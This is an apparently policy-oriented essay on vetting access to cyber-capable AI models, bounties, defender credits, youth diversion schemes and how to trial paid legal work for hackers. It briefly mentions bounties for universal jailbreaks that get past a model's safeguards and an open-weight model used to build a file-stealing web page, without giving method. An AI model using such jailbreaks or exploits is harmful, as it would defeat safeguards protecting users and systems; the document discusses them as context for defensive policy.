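The direct evidence that vetting excludes honest researchers is mostly anecdotal. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, Alenezi describes failing the identity check about ten times with a national ID and a passport. TAC stands for Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's name for this kind of vetting. Alenezi hunts bugs for a Saudi bounty platform, and Saudi Arabia is on OpenAI's list of supported countries. A South Korean user in the same thread failed more than 100 times to capture an ID card, after which the system would not start a new check. Another user had no trouble on an iPhone.

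In August, users in the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) reported that their approved access had disappeared and that OpenAI's system then judged them ineligible. OpenAI has acknowledged an error in its verification process, apologised and invited the affected users to reapply, but its support staff cannot overrule a failed check. Anthropic, by contrast, lets people who have used up their verification attempts ask for a review and accepts photo ID from "most countries", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

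People who pass a check rarely write about it on a help forum, so we cannot estimate from these threads how often honest applicants fail. They also don't show that poorer countries fare worse, since Saudi Arabia and South Korea are not poor. But some of the written rules probably do put people from poorer countries at a disadvantage. The identity check in OpenAI's *API organization verification*, which is separate from Daybreak, requires an ID from a supported country. A Venezuelan programmer living in Spain with only a Venezuelan passport would presumably fail it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says OpenAI also blocks users who pay with a method from an unsupported country.

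Reputation may also affect who gets approved. AppSec Santa (2026), a security practitioner's site, suggests from early approvals at Anthropic that published work and a link to a known organisation help. That is one person's impression, and Anthropic has since rewritten its tiers. If it still holds, people who have already found legal work have the best chance of approval. The companies could settle the question by publishing how many people from each country apply, pass and fail.

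### What strict vetting costs

Suppose 1,000 people in a region apply for access and 20 of them intend to commit crimes. A strict check rejects 16 of the 20, along with 294 of the 980 honest applicants. If 1% of those 294 turned to crime because of the rejection, the check would create about three offenders while denying the model to 16 people who intended to commit crimes. The two numbers would be equal at about 5.4%. A rate that high seems unlikely, so the stronger objection to strict vetting is that the 294 honest applicants can no longer do defensive work as well.

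The comparison also depends on what rejected people can use instead. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without an identity check. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that one such model, GLM-5.3, has reached the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict its Mythos Preview model in April. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert had argued that releasing such a model would speed up attacks without causing a disaster. He largely stood by this after a wave of serious flaws emerged in October, but said he was nervous about it.

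A smaller gap between restricted and open-weight models weakens both the case for strict vetting and the complaint against it. If GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, were as good as the restricted models, vetting would prevent little misuse, which is why people sometimes call it pointless. But an honest researcher who was rejected would also lose little, because they could use GLM-5.3 instead.

While restricted models stay ahead of free ones, vetted access can work like a pay rise for legal hacking. Suppose that finding a flaw takes ten hours with a restricted model and 40 with a free one, and that a hacker values an hour at $20. The restricted model then saves the hacker 30 hours, worth $600, on each flaw. If hackers can use it only for legal work, a bounty could be $600 lower than the criminal price and still compete. A dishonest user could still find a flaw with the restricted model and sell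 the flaw to criminals, but this is riskier because Anthropic normally keeps records of what people in its programme do.

### Money for AI flaws, credits and repairs

Bounties for flaws in AI systems are the legal way to earn that is closest to AI misuse. Google pays up to $20,000 for a serious flaw in its Gemini systems, according to Dataconomy's *Ethical hackers invited*. Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of subjects. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited applications from experienced testers and people with demonstrated expertise in jailbreaks. Reporting a jailbreak can make the model harder for everyone to misuse, which is useful even if the finder would never have done any harm. But the invitation favours people who have already done this work legally, which limits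 how far the program can draw people away from misuse.

Much larger sums come as free or subsidised use of AI models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, after $4 million in direct donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be used over about six months. The programme starts in the United States and gives priority to organisations such as water systems, local governments and small banks. Nonprofits and open-source maintainers can also apply, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying doesn't guarantee funding.

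| Offer | Amount | Who can receive it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google bounty for AI flaws | Up to $20,000 per flaw | People who report a qualifying flaw | Cash |
| Anthropic donations | $4 million in total | Open-source security organisations | Cash |
| Anthropic Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in total | Organisations helping open-source maintainers | Credits |
| OpenAI Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion in total | Defenders with limited resources, first in the US | Subsidised access, training and support |

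A volunteer maintainer who receives $10,000 in free computing credits can repair more flaws but earns no more than before, unless a funder also pays for their time. In the model of how people choose between legal work and crime, credits make legal work easier without directly raising legal income. Most recipients are also organisations that would never have attacked anyone. The credits may still prevent a great deal of harm by improving defences against all attackers, but that benefit is separate from diverting skilled people away from misuse.

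Paying people to repair flaws makes more sense now that companies have long queues of unrepaired ones. Repair work also gives newcomers a public record of useful work that employers can check. In 2021 Google and the Linux Foundation started a pilot that paid $505 for small security improvements to important open-source projects and $10,000 or more for large ones. OpenAI now supports Patch the Planet, which helps more than 30 open-source projects repair reported flaws.

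Fixing flaws requires more trust than finding them, because the person fixing them changes the software. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and then hid a back door in it. A dishonest contributor could also plant flaws and collect money for fixing them. Paying only after an experienced maintainer has reviewed the change would reduce both risks, but it would take more of the maintainers' already scarce time.

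### Who can collect the money

A researcher who cannot use a restricted model can use an open-weight one instead, but a researcher without a bank account that can receive the reward has no such alternative. Besides checking identities, HackerOne must follow US sanctions. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it stopped paying hackers in Russia and Belarus. It also blocked payments to some hackers in Ukraine by mistake, then apologised, TechCrunch reported. Given Ukraine's place in the cybercrime ranking, the error affected a country where diverting skilled people from crime could matter a great deal.

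Russian companies opened their own bounty platforms that year, so Russian hackers still had some legal outlets. Nobody seems to have followed those who lost their foreign income to find out whether they moved to the Russian platforms, took jobs or sold flaws elsewhere. Such a study would be useful, but the war changed so much else in Russia that the results would be hard to interpret.

Sanctions law leaves companies little room to pay people in some places, but they have more freedom to lower ordinary administrative barriers. They could accept more kinds of identity document, offer several payment methods and let people appeal to a human reviewer. A local university or security association could also vouch for people who have no employer. Weaker checks would make it easier for North Korean workers to collect money under false names, so it would be sensible to start with small payments and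 ask for more proof as the amounts grow.

### Youth programmes and warnings

Pay can do little to steer a 14-year-old who launches a cyberattack on an opponent in an online game towards legal work. Britain's Cyber Choices programme, which the National Crime Agency coordinates and regional police teams deliver, is meant for young people like this. Parents, teachers and police officers can refer someone who seems to be drifting into computer crime. Officers explain the law, sometimes on a home visit, and suggest legal ways to use the same skills, such as competitions, courses and apprenticeships. Counts of referrals and events measure the programme's reach, but no known evaluation compares participants' later offending with that of similar young people who didn't take part.

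The Dutch Hack_Right programme starts later, once someone has been caught. Police and prosecutors set it up for first-time computer offenders aged 12 to 30, as an alternative or addition to ordinary punishment. Participants make amends, learn where the legal limits are, get coaching and see what legal hacking involves, often at a security company. Schiks, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt evaluated the programme's design and delivery in *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?*, but with few participants and no comparison group, they could not show whether it reduced reoffending.

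The best results come from a much cheaper measure, search advertising. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling young men in the UK who searched for attack-for-hire services that such attacks were illegal. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues found that the number of attacks in the UK stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks in the United States continued to rise. They counted attacks rather than participants, so their figures include any attacks by people who replaced those who were deterred. But the comparison covers only two countries over one period, so something else may have stopped the growth in the UK.

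In a randomised experiment, Maimon and colleagues (2014) set up decoy computers for hackers to break into and showed a warning message on some of them. Intruders who got the warning left sooner but did not break in less often, which suggests that warnings have limits once an intrusion has started.

A warning may be enough for a teenager who doesn't know that a cyberattack is a crime, but a programmer who writes malware for a living already knows it's illegal. Police could therefore use warnings widely and reserve paid work for older people whose main problem is a lack of legal work.

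### Does paying former offenders reward crime?

Many people would object to giving a convicted hacker a paid place that an equally poor and equally skilled law-abiding programmer can't get. The programmer might reasonably conclude that breaking the law would have been better for their career. People may also commit crimes to qualify. Uber's payment to the intruders who stole its users' data is the clearest example of a bad incentive, because it rewarded the crime itself.

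Supporters of paid schemes reply that a wage is payment for work. People who have served a sentence have to earn money, and they have less to lose by offending again if they are shut out of security jobs. The public also benefits if $18,000 in wages prevents a ransomware attack that would cost a hospital $800,000.

If entry requires a conviction, people probably have little incentive to commit a crime to qualify. In the earlier worked example, a conviction cost the programmer $200,000, far more than he could gain from a chance at an $18,000 job. If the scheme also accepts people who say they are at risk of offending, they are more likely to exaggerate that risk than to commit a crime. This would waste money on people who would never have offended, but it wouldn't cause crime. The American programme for weapons scientists had similar trouble checking who belonged in it.

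A programme in Richmond, California, has tested the idea on a more serious crime. It chose the young men it thought most likely to shoot someone, gave them mentors and paid them up to $1,000 a month for meeting personal goals. Matthay, Farkas and colleagues (2019) compared Richmond with a weighted combination of other Californian places. They estimated that the programme was associated with 55% fewer deaths and hospital visits from gun violence a year, but 16% more from other kinds of violence. This is some evidence against the fear that such payments increase the crime they are meant to prevent. However, the study covered only one city and couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the mentors.

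The objection is strong against paying someone to return stolen data or to refrain from an attack, because both payments make the threat more profitable. It is much weaker against hiring former offenders on the same terms as everyone else. A scheme that reserves places for them could count only offences committed before it was announced, so nobody could qualify by committing a new one. That safeguard would weaken if the government launched a new scheme every few years and people came to expect the next one.

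### How to test a paid channel

A good trial would offer paid security work to a random selection of the people who want it and compare their later offending with that of the rest. If a scheme has 500 places and 1,000 suitable applicants, a lottery is also a fair way to choose. Both groups should get the same training and mentoring. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the pay itself had reduced offending, which is the problem with both Richmond and the Chicago summer jobs.

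Applicants could include people the police have warned, young adults leaving programmes such as Hack_Right, and self-taught programmers in towns with few employers. The work could be repairing open-source software under supervision. Judging by the Liberian experiment, the scheme should pay monthly rather than in one large sum. Follow-up should last at least two years after the payments end, in case crime rises then, as it did in Brazil.

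The trial would have to be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people without the offer whom researchers would find offending, and p₂ is the same share among people with the offer. The table shows how much the answer depends on detection.

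| True share who offend, without and with the offer | Share of offenders detected | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | All | About 430 |
| 10% and 7% | All | About 1,350 |
| 10% and 5% | One in ten | About 4,700 |
| 10% and 7% | One in ten | About 14,700 |

Police records alone would therefore be a poor measure. The Dutch study also found so few suspected hackers in more than a decade that a trial in one small country would produce too few arrests. Researchers would need to run the trial in several countries and find better ways to detect offences. They could survey participants confidentially, look for their usernames on criminal forums and, with their consent, ask AI companies whether their accounts had been flagged for misuse. The companies' answers would measure AI misuse directly but would not cover open-weight models.

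Offering the scheme to randomly chosen individuals can't show whether a criminal group replaces the people it loses. Starting the scheme in some regions a year before others could help. Researchers could then compare how many local people, including those who never applied, commit computer crimes in the early and late regions. This count would still miss replacements from other countries, so researchers should also watch whether criminal groups advertise for new staff.

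The final figure should be the cost per offence prevented:

K = C / [Δ · (1 − r)]

C is the extra cost for each person offered a paid place, after subtracting the value of the work. Δ (delta) is the average number of offences the offer prevents per person, and r is the share of those offences that replacements commit instead. Suppose a place costs $18,000 a year, the repairs are worth $6,000 and each offer prevents 0.2 offences. Without replacement, each prevented offence costs $60,000. If replacements commit half of those offences, the cost rises to $120,000. That would be well worth paying to prevent a ransomware attack that causes $815,000 of damage, but far too much to stop a teenager from knocking a rival out of a game.
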